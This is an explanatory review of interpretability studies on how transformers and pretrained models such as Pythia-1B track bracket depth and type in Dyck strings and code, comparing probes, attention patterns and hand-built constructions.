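Wen and colleagues trained networks with a minimal first layer on strings shorter than 28 tokens and tested them on strings of 400 to 500 tokens. Among networks trained on complete strings, the less balanced ones did worse. Penalizing networks when extra matched pairs at the start of a string changed their predictions improved both balance and accuracy. When they trained networks on unfinished prefixes instead, imbalance no longer predicted accuracy, but the penalty still helped.

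### How much attention varies between training runs

To test whether training finds these many solutions, Wen and colleagues trained two-layer networks with one head and vectors of 50 numbers on Dyck-(2, 4). All reached at least 97% accuracy on closing brackets, but their second-layer attention often wasn't stack-like and varied with the random starting weights.

The difference between two attention matrices is measured as the sum of the squared differences between their entries. On a 16-token string, the average over 40 sets of starting weights was 2.20 with a positional encoding and 2.27 without one. For pairs of random attention matrices, it was 2.85.

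The comparison with random matrices is less informative than it looks. Random attention is spread out, so two random matrices aren't very far apart. If two networks each put all their attention in one row on a single token, but on different ones, that row alone adds 2 to the distance between them. A total of 2.20 could therefore mean that the networks disagree completely at one position and agree almost everywhere else, or that they differ a little at every position. The published heat maps are better evidence that many of the networks don't attend to the top open bracket.

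The layers differ clearly in a larger set of runs that used 19-token strings and a slightly different architecture. The random baseline for these runs is 3.33.

| Bracket types | Depth limit | Layers in network | Variation, layer 1 | Variation, layer 2 | Variation, layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.05 | 7.7 | – |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 0.07 | 5.1 | 24.1 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 0.09 | 7.6 | – |
| 2 | 8 | 3 | 0.06 | 5.6 | 23.6 |
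| 3 | 4 | 2 | 0.18 | 9.3 | – |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 0.23 | 8.4 | 25.7 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 0.18 | 7.0 | – |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 0.15 | 6.3 | 25.5 |

First-layer attention is close to uniform and nearly the same in every run, as both depth lookup and slot counting predict. Attention varies most between runs in the third layer. The differences there are more than 60% of the maximum, which is just under 40, so attention must often fall on entirely different tokens in different runs.

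Some of this variation may not affect the predictions. On unfinished prefixes, for example, some networks attended mostly to the current token and others mostly to the start of the string. In the proof's construction, the start marker has a value vector of zero, so any amount of attention to it leaves the normalised output unchanged. If trained networks do something similar, their attention maps can look very different even when their calculations are almost the same.

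The freedom that the theorem describes is not the main source of the variation either. When the researchers fixed a minimal first layer with a separate coordinate for each combination of token and depth, the variation on the 16-token string fell from over 2 to 0.24. Many balanced patterns were still possible, but training repeatedly produced similar ones. Changing the learning rate or the form of the first-layer vectors produced other patterns.

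### Why the Dyck-(20, 10) networks look more alike

Wen and colleagues concluded that stack-like attention "should not be expected from standard training". But Friedman and colleagues found it in their networks trained on Dyck-(20, 10), and Sharma and colleagues found it in nearly all of theirs, including those trained on four harder languages. The blocking experiments also show that these later networks depend on stack-like attention.

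One possible explanation is vector size, which limits both the balanced construction and slot counting. The languages in the table above need at most 24 directions, one for each combination of bracket type and depth, and these fit easily into vectors of 50 numbers. Dyck-(20, 10) needs 200 directions, but the networks have only 32 or 64 numbers per vector. Unless the networks compress the information, looking up one bracket at a time is more practical.

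The experiments also differ in string length and training, so this remains a guess. A simple test would be to train networks of increasing width on Dyck-(20, 10). If space is the cause, attention should become less concentrated, or vary more between runs, once the vectors have room for all 200 directions.

### Do these results limit probes or only attention maps?

The balance theorem limits what we can learn from attention maps, but it doesn't directly limit probes. A probe is more reliable than the attention map in the theorem's construction.

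After matched brackets cancel, the second attention layer's output is a sum of one direction for each open bracket. In the prefix `( [ ] { ( )`, only `(` at depth 1 and `{` at depth 2 remain open. With uniform attention, each has a component of about 0.71 after normalisation. If the network gives `{` ten times as much weight as `(`, the components are about 0.995 and 0.1. A linear probe can recover the same stack from both outputs even though the attention maps differ, but noise in a trained network might hide the smaller component.

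This version of slot counting also works on long strings. The differences in the compiled program shrink in proportion to 1/i, but layer normalisation applied directly to the attention output restores them to full size. The standard GPT design instead adds the attention output to the residual stream before normalising. Wen and colleagues note that the balanced signal then fades as strings grow longer, so the construction no longer works at every length. A failure to read deep entries late in a string could therefore depend on where the network normalises its vectors.

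The theorem shows that a suitable network exists, but it doesn't guarantee that a probe will find the whole stack in a trained network. Other balanced networks could keep less information about the lower entries.

Wen and colleagues also show that a single weight matrix isn't enough to identify what a whole network does. They prove that a large random transformer almost certainly contains good approximations of any two given smaller ones, which an experimenter could uncover by setting some weights to zero. The two pruned networks can have an identical matrix at any chosen place while computing different functions. The proof relies on unusual networks in which many layers do almost nothing, so it doesn't show that this is typical.

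Attention patterns can also look meaningful when they aren't. The same researchers trained transformers to copy bracket strings, and some heads attended mainly to closing brackets. That pattern doesn't help with copying, which the residual stream can do without attention.

### A run that retrieved the bracket early

Sharma and colleagues repeated their training with other random starting weights. One of these runs reached similar accuracy on distant closers, but its specialised attention was in the first layer instead of the second. None of the constructions works this way, and the researchers leave the run as an open question.

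The first-layer head can't be doing the whole lookup. Its scores depend only on the tokens and their positions, because no earlier layer has computed the depth. Consider these prefixes:

- `( { [ ] }`, where the top open bracket is `(` at position 1
- `( ) [ { }`, where the top open bracket is `[` at position 3

Both prefixes have `(` at position 1, `[` at position 3 and `}` at position 5, so the head must give `(` the same score in both, and likewise for `[`. But it would have to score `(` higher in the first prefix and `[` higher in the second. No choice of weights can do that, so the rest of the network must resolve at least some of these cases. Probing for the top open bracket after the first layer would show how much of this computation is complete by then.

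In their English task, one of four runs also did part of the retrieval in the first layer. Blocking the verb's attention to the subject in the second layer alone did not disable the retrieval, but blocking it in both layers did. This is less puzzling because finding the subject in a fixed sentence template doesn't require information about nesting.

### What a match between probe and construction supports

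Depth lookup and slot counting both predict that a probe can read depth after the first layer. A match there is evidence that depth information is available before the second attention layer, but it does not distinguish between them.

Second-layer attention is more useful. Slot counting would spread it evenly, but the Dyck-(20, 10) networks put 98% of it on one opener, which is strong evidence that they don't use that method. This favours some form of lookup, but not necessarily lookup by depth, since any information that identifies the opener would produce the same attention map. Depth is the best candidate because of how the keys and queries align. The experiment proposed earlier, which swaps in a false depth, would directly test whether the lookup uses depth.

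Success on the task also doesn't show which hand-built construction a trained model resembles. Altabaa and colleagues compare theories of what transformers can learn, and two of these predict, for different reasons, that bounded-depth Dyck languages are easy. One assumes that each head attends to a single position, and the other, C-RASP, assumes uniform attention. Trained transformers aren't limited to either kind of attention. They learn tasks that require averaging over the whole input, which the single-position theory predicts are hard, and a retrieval task that C-RASP predicts is hard. A trained network could therefore combine parts of depth lookup and slot counting.

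Storing the whole stack is most plausible for networks trained on Dyck-(2, 4), where the vectors have room for it and attention varies between runs. Probing those networks for the bracket below the top, with controls for the bracket counts, would show whether the ones that don't attend to the top open bracket store the stack instead.

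## Do pretrained language models carry the same information?

Pretrained models learn about brackets from source code and ordinary text, where brackets are only a small part of what they predict. Linear probes can still read depth and the type of the top open bracket from their activations, at least roughly. Deleting the activation directions fitted to the stack makes the models much worse at matching brackets. The evidence that the activations encode the order of the open brackets is much weaker.

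In *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models*, Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues (2022) fitted probes to the language model GPT-2 to predict the next action of a parser, a program that uses a stack of words to build a sentence's grammatical tree. Their most successful probe receives the vectors of the two words on top of the parser's stack, so the probe supplies the stack rather than finding one in the network. They then edited GPT-2's vectors to favour one reading of an ambiguous opening such as "Even though the band left the party". Continuations that fit this reading became more likely, but the researchers call the effects small in absolute terms.

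### How well Pythia-1B matches brackets

The fullest study of brackets in a pretrained model is *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, by Ji, Wang and Sun, which examines Pythia-1B. The model has 16 layers, numbered 0 to 15, each with eight attention heads and one feed-forward network. Without training it further, the researchers give it the prompt "Brackets:" followed by a string from Dyck-(2, 10) or Dyck-(4, 16). Wherever the next token is a closing bracket, they check whether the model ranks that bracket first in its vocabulary.

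With four bracket types, the model ranks the correct closer first at 59.5% of the scored positions. It ranks an opener first at 31.0%, a wrong closer at 6.0% and some other token at 3.5%. An opener is legal at 89% of these positions. If the model has to choose among the four closers, it is right 86.0% of the time.

A perfect predictor would still score 100%, because the sampler closes a bracket with probability 0.55 and gives each of the four openers only about 0.11. But Pythia-1B never trained on this sampler and has to estimate from the prompt how often brackets close. The 86.0% is therefore a better measure of how well it retains bracket types, though it includes easy cases right after an opener.

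### A circuit with five stages

The researchers zeroed the output of each head and feed-forward part to find which parts of the model matter. They also restored parts one by one to a damaged model until it recovered 80% of the original contrast, the score of the correct closer minus that of a randomly chosen wrong one. They then used attention patterns, probes and further interventions to propose a role for each of 26 parts.

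| Stage | Parts of the model | Evidence for the role |
|---|---|---|
| Encode the token | Layer 0, all eight heads and the feed-forward part | The feed-forward part receives only the current token, so it works as a lookup table |
| Update the stack | Feed-forward parts of layers 1–5, three heads in layers 1 and 2 | Removing the stack directions from their outputs lowers accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8% |
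| Read the required type | Five heads in layers 7, 9 and 14 | They carry type information from openers to the current position |
| Turn the type into a closer | Feed-forward part of layer 11 | Removing the directions that separate the four closers costs 8.4 points |
| Shape the final prediction | Feed-forward parts of layers 13–15 | Removing the same directions from any one of them raises accuracy by 2.5 to 2.8 points |

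The last row means that three late parts work against the correct answer. *Failure by Interference* (2025) describes a similar conflict in models such as CodeLlama-7b and attributes their errors on closing parentheses to unreliable components that outweigh reliable ones.

The name of the second stage overstates the experimental results, which show that these parts write information related to the stack, but not that they push and pop entries. The parts also contribute unequally. Removing the stack directions from layer 3's feed-forward part alone causes a drop of 18.7 points, compared with 2.5 points for layer 1 and no drop for layer 2.

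Accuracy after the full removal is 14.8%, below the 25% expected from always predicting a closer of random type, so the damaged model must often predict something other than a closer. It also keeps 37% of the original contrast, so it still tends to score the correct closer above a wrong one. The removal seems to damage both the choice of bracket type and the prediction of whether to close at all, which is consistent with the removed subspace including depth.

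Pythia-1B's first layer differs from that of the hand-built depth lookup and slot counting designs, where first-layer attention heads count brackets. In Pythia-1B, replacing the output of all eight layer-0 heads with their average output at each position removes only 3.9% of the contrast on Dyck strings. This replacement deletes any information about the particular prefix from the heads' output, so if the model uses a bracket count to choose the closing bracket, it probably computes most of that count in later layers.

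The circuit also changes during training. With two bracket types, the search needs 24 parts to recover 80% of the contrast at step 1,000, but only 13 at the end of training. One of the layer-7 readers helps early and slightly hurts by the end, while another does nothing at first and becomes useful later.

### The additive stack code

To find the stack directions, the researchers fit the additive code introduced earlier, in which each occupied slot adds an occupancy vector o and a type vector e to a constant b. The example stack `( {` has the code

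b + (o₁ + e₁,₍) + (o₂ + e₂,{).

The four type vectors for a slot add up to zero, so they span at most three dimensions. Occupancy adds one more, so each slot needs four dimensions. The language allows 16 open brackets, but the fit covers only six slots, which gives the 24 dimensions.

A code like this doesn't have to record order. If each bracket type had the same type vector in every slot, the sum of the type vectors would be the same for `( {` and `{ (`. The code would then contain only the depth and the number of open brackets of each type. Whether Pythia-1B stores a stack or just these counts depends on how much the type vectors differ from slot to slot.

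The full 24 dimensions don't show whether the slots really differ. The researchers count any direction at least about a millionth as strong as the strongest one, so even small errors in the fit would make the slots look different.

They also study the code in fully nested strings with depths from 1 to 15. In every slot, the four type vectors are about equally far from each other, forming a nearly regular tetrahedron. After the best rotation, each slot's tetrahedron has a similarity of at least 0.948 to the first slot's. But the rotation removes any difference in the directions the tetrahedra point, which is the difference that would encode order.

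The type vectors differ in length, which could preserve some information about order. Those for slot 15 are about six times as long as those for slot 1. However, these strings nest no deeper than slot 15, so a bracket there is always the top open bracket, while the one in slot 1 is usually far below the top. The difference could therefore mean that the model represents recent brackets more strongly, without giving each slot its own code.

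Although the fitted code accounts for only 8.1% of the total variation in the vectors at layer 5 and 13.1% at layer 15, the deletion shows that the model relies on the code's directions. But the four sets of directions that the researchers identify, for tokens, the stack, positions and answers, don't capture everything the circuit uses. Restricting 24 of the circuit's parts to these directions keeps 76.3% of the contrast, while restricting them to a similar number of directions chosen only because the outputs vary most along them keeps 90.3%.

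### How much of the stack can a probe read?

The researchers also fit logistic regressions at layer 5 to predict the type in each of the bottom four slots. They use 128 strings to fit the probes and 384 others to test them. Guessing at random among four equally common types would be right 25% of the time, but guessing from the bracket counts, the shortcut described earlier, could do much better.

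The last column below gives the best result such guesses could achieve, based on the number of test positions where each slot is occupied and assuming that the sampler draws types independently.

| Slot, from the bottom | Probe accuracy | After deleting stack directions | After deleting random directions | Guessing from counts of open brackets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.4% | 45.2% | 79.2% | at most 73% |
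| 2 | 60.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% | at most 58% |
| 3 | 56.9% | 37.1% | 56.0% | at most 54% |
| 4 | 50.0% | 20.5% | 49.0% | at most 53% |

The probes clearly beat the counts only in the first slot, and in the fourth they fall short of the best score that counts could achieve. The probes predict the stack just before the current token, but they also have access to that token, and if it is a closer, its type matches that of the top entry. With the counts and the current token, a probe could roughly match the first score and beat the other three. The scores are therefore compatible with representations that encode which brackets are open but not their order. A test on prefixes with the same current token and the same open brackets in a different order would show whether the probes can recover anything more.

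Deleting the stack directions lowers all four scores far more than deleting random directions does, so the probes depend on the stack directions. But the researchers don't refit the probes after the deletion, and a refitted probe might still recover the types.

### Comparison with slot counting

The additive code resembles the hand-built design that keeps a separate count for every depth and bracket type. The researchers don't make this comparison themselves, but the algebra is simple. Let x_{i,a} be that design's difference between openers and closers of type a in slot i, which is 1 if the slot now holds type a and 0 otherwise. The code can then be written as

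b + Σ x_{i,a}(o_i + e_{i,a}).

A network that stored all these differences could produce the code with a single matrix. But a network could also fit the formula without storing them all. If its type vectors were the same in every slot, it would fit while storing only depth and the counts of open brackets.

In the compiled slot-counting program, averaging makes the signal for an occupied slot fade with position. Researchers could test whether the signal also fades in Pythia-1B. If it stayed the same size as strings grew longer, the model would need some way to undo the averaging.

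Later layers look more like retrieval. One head in layer 14 gives its highest attention to the matching opener in 17.6% of cases, averaged over distances of 2 to 24 tokens. Removing the part of its attention score that encodes relative position lowers this only to 15.3%, while keeping only that part lowers it to 0.04%. The head therefore finds openers mainly by their content, whereas slot counting doesn't require attention to individual openers. The head is far less focused than the second layer of the small Dyck-(20, 10) networks, which puts at least 98% of its attention on the right opener. However, other heads in Pythia-1B have a similar function.

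### Weaker effects on ordinary text

On brackets in natural text, Pythia-1B is more accurate to begin with and loses less when the stack directions disappear.

| Test strings | Scored closers | Original accuracy | Without stack directions | Without answer directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-(4, 16) | 5,493 | 60.1% | 20.9% | 34.1% |
| Natural text | 177 | 83.6% | 58.2% | 76.8% |

Deleting the stack directions removes about two thirds of the accuracy on Dyck strings and just under a third on natural text. The researchers fitted the directions on Dyck strings, so they may miss part of what the model uses elsewhere. Natural text also contains clues that Dyck strings lack, such as the words inside the brackets. The 25-point loss on natural text is too large to be chance, even with 177 closers, but the comparison includes no random deletion for natural text, so some of the loss could come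 from general damage to the model.

The same parts of the model don't always matter in both settings. The researchers ranked all 144 heads and feed-forward parts in each setting by how much removing them changes the predictions, and the correlation between the two rankings is 0.67.

### Frozen Pythia-1.4B

*Refit the Probe* fits probes to a larger model, Pythia-1.4B, without changing its weights. A probe for nesting depth in Dyck-2 strings reaches 73.2% accuracy at layer 3 of 24, compared with 9.1% for guessing uniformly among eleven depths. A probe for the top open bracket reaches 85.9% at layer 7, scored on closing brackets far from their openers, as in the small-network test.

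Depth therefore peaks before bracket type, as depth lookup requires. But slot counting predicts the same order, and depth can be easy to read before any training, as the untrained Pythia-1B showed. Chance on the bracket-type test is 50%, but token counts alone gave 75.5%, so only the last 10 points or so of the 85.9% result could support a claim about bracket order.

At 1.4 billion parameters, the training target no longer affects whether a probe can read this type. Those runs update the models' weights, and the probe scores between 84.4% and 87.1% at four checkpoints, two from Pythia and two from Mamba, once the models have reached similar accuracy on their tasks.

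The frozen model's 85.9% lies within this range, which supports the explanation that pretraining had already made the type readable and the new training left it in place. The published scores are listed by architecture, not by training target, so they support this explanation less directly than the small-network comparison did. An earlier Pythia run, at a different level of task accuracy, scored near chance. Further training can apparently make the type unreadable for a while, and comparing runs at different stages can make this look like a difference between architectures.

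### The best-probed layer is not the most fragile

In other experiments, *Refit the Probe* fine-tunes smaller pretrained models to output the depth of Dyck-2 strings. For each layer, it fits a depth probe and then deletes one of the probe's directions while the model runs. The accuracy losses below are percentages of the model's accuracy above chance, with standard deviations over four training runs. Layers are numbered from 0.

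| Model | Layers | Best-probed layer | Loss there | Layer with the largest loss | Loss there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 11 | 18.6 ± 3.9 | 7 | 30.2 ± 19.0 |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 22 | 3.8 ± 4.5 | 9 | 21.2 ± 23.0 |
| Mamba-130M | 24 | 23 | 0.7 ± 0.6 | 19 | 46.3 ± 19.9 |

In both Pythia models, the probe reaches 98.8% accuracy at its best layer, but deleting the probe's direction at that layer does less damage than deleting the direction found several layers earlier. An early deletion changes the input to every later layer, so errors can build up. Late layers may also encode depth in more directions, so each one matters less.

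The difference is clear for Mamba but less certain for Pythia, where the largest losses vary widely between runs. Picking the layer with the largest loss out of 12 or 24 also tends to exaggerate the loss. Since a refitted probe recovers depth after such a deletion, these losses measure how much the model depends on one direction rather than on depth itself.

Deleting 256 directions from Pythia-160M removes about 92% of its accuracy above chance, while deleting random directions removes 42%. Even after the 256 directions are deleted, a new probe predicts depth correctly 42% of the time. A wider network can store the same quantity in more places, making it harder to erase without damaging everything else.

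### Bracket depth in Python code

Dyck strings contain only brackets, so *Refit the Probe* also tests fine-tuned models on Python functions. A program scans the code, adds one at each `(`, `[` or `{`, and subtracts one at each closer. Each token's label is the count at its last non-blank character. The program doesn't recognise comments or quoted text, so a bracket inside a comment changes the count even though Python ignores it.

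Most code is not deeply nested, and only seven of the 16 possible depth labels occur in 2,000 passages. This is why the probe was already right at 85.9% of tokens at the input of Pythia-160M, before any layer had combined information from different tokens. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy for each depth, so rare depths count as much as common ones. It differs from ordinary accuracy by as much as 55 points on this task.

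The layer at which probe accuracy levels off is more informative than the final accuracy. The probe comes within one point of its best accuracy 55% of the way through Pythia-160M and 83% of the way through Mamba-130M. Depth was also readable earlier in the transformer on Dyck strings, so that pattern carries over to real code. Because the labels are skewed, these results don't show how well either model tracks deep nesting.

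### A depth circuit that researchers can fool

Researchers can trace where a readable depth signal comes from in a model with fewer connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, train transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, leaving only about one in a thousand non-zero in the sparsest models. They then look for the smallest set of units, such as neurons and attention channels, that can perform a given task when they hold every other unit at its average value.

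One task is to end a list with `]` if it is flat or `]]` if it is nested. The circuit works in three steps:

1. The token `[` activates a few channels, which are single coordinates of the residual stream.
2. A head in layer 2 averages this signal over all the tokens so far and writes the result to one channel.
3. A head in layer 4 uses that channel as its query. It becomes active only if the value is high enough, and then favours `]]`.

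Gao and colleagues call the channel in the second step "list depth". The averaging is similar to that in the first attention layer of depth lookup, which computes depth divided by position. But the circuit as they describe it counts only opening brackets. After `[[1, 2], [3, 4`, there have been three opening brackets, although the depth is 2. The channel is therefore closer to the share of tokens that are opening brackets, which is enough to separate flat lists from nested ones in the task's examples.

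Knowing the circuit let the researchers predict how it would fail. An unmatched `[` in a comment before a flat list raises the average, and the model wrongly predicts `]]`. A very long nested list lowers the average, and the model fails to predict `]]`. If the threshold were 0.1, two openers among 10 tokens would pass it with an average of 0.2, but two among 40 would fall short at 0.05. In the real model, the wrong predictions on long lists closely follow the fall in the channel's value.

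Ordinary dense models of similar ability also fail on long lists. This suggests that they rely on an average too, though similar errors don't prove that they have the same circuit.

The researchers had to simplify the sparse circuit somewhat by hand. A head in layer 3 repeats much of the layer-2 computation, so they removed it and scaled up the layer-2 signal to compensate. Replacing the layer-3 contribution with a rescaled copy of the layer-2 signal increases the model's prediction error by less than a fifth as much as deleting it, which supports treating the two as mostly redundant.

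A linear probe for depth would probably do well on this model if the lists all had similar lengths and layouts. Its accuracy should fall when list length varies independently of depth, because the channel it reads mixes the two. Depth probes on Pythia also need to be tested with depth held constant while the numbers of tokens and closed brackets vary.
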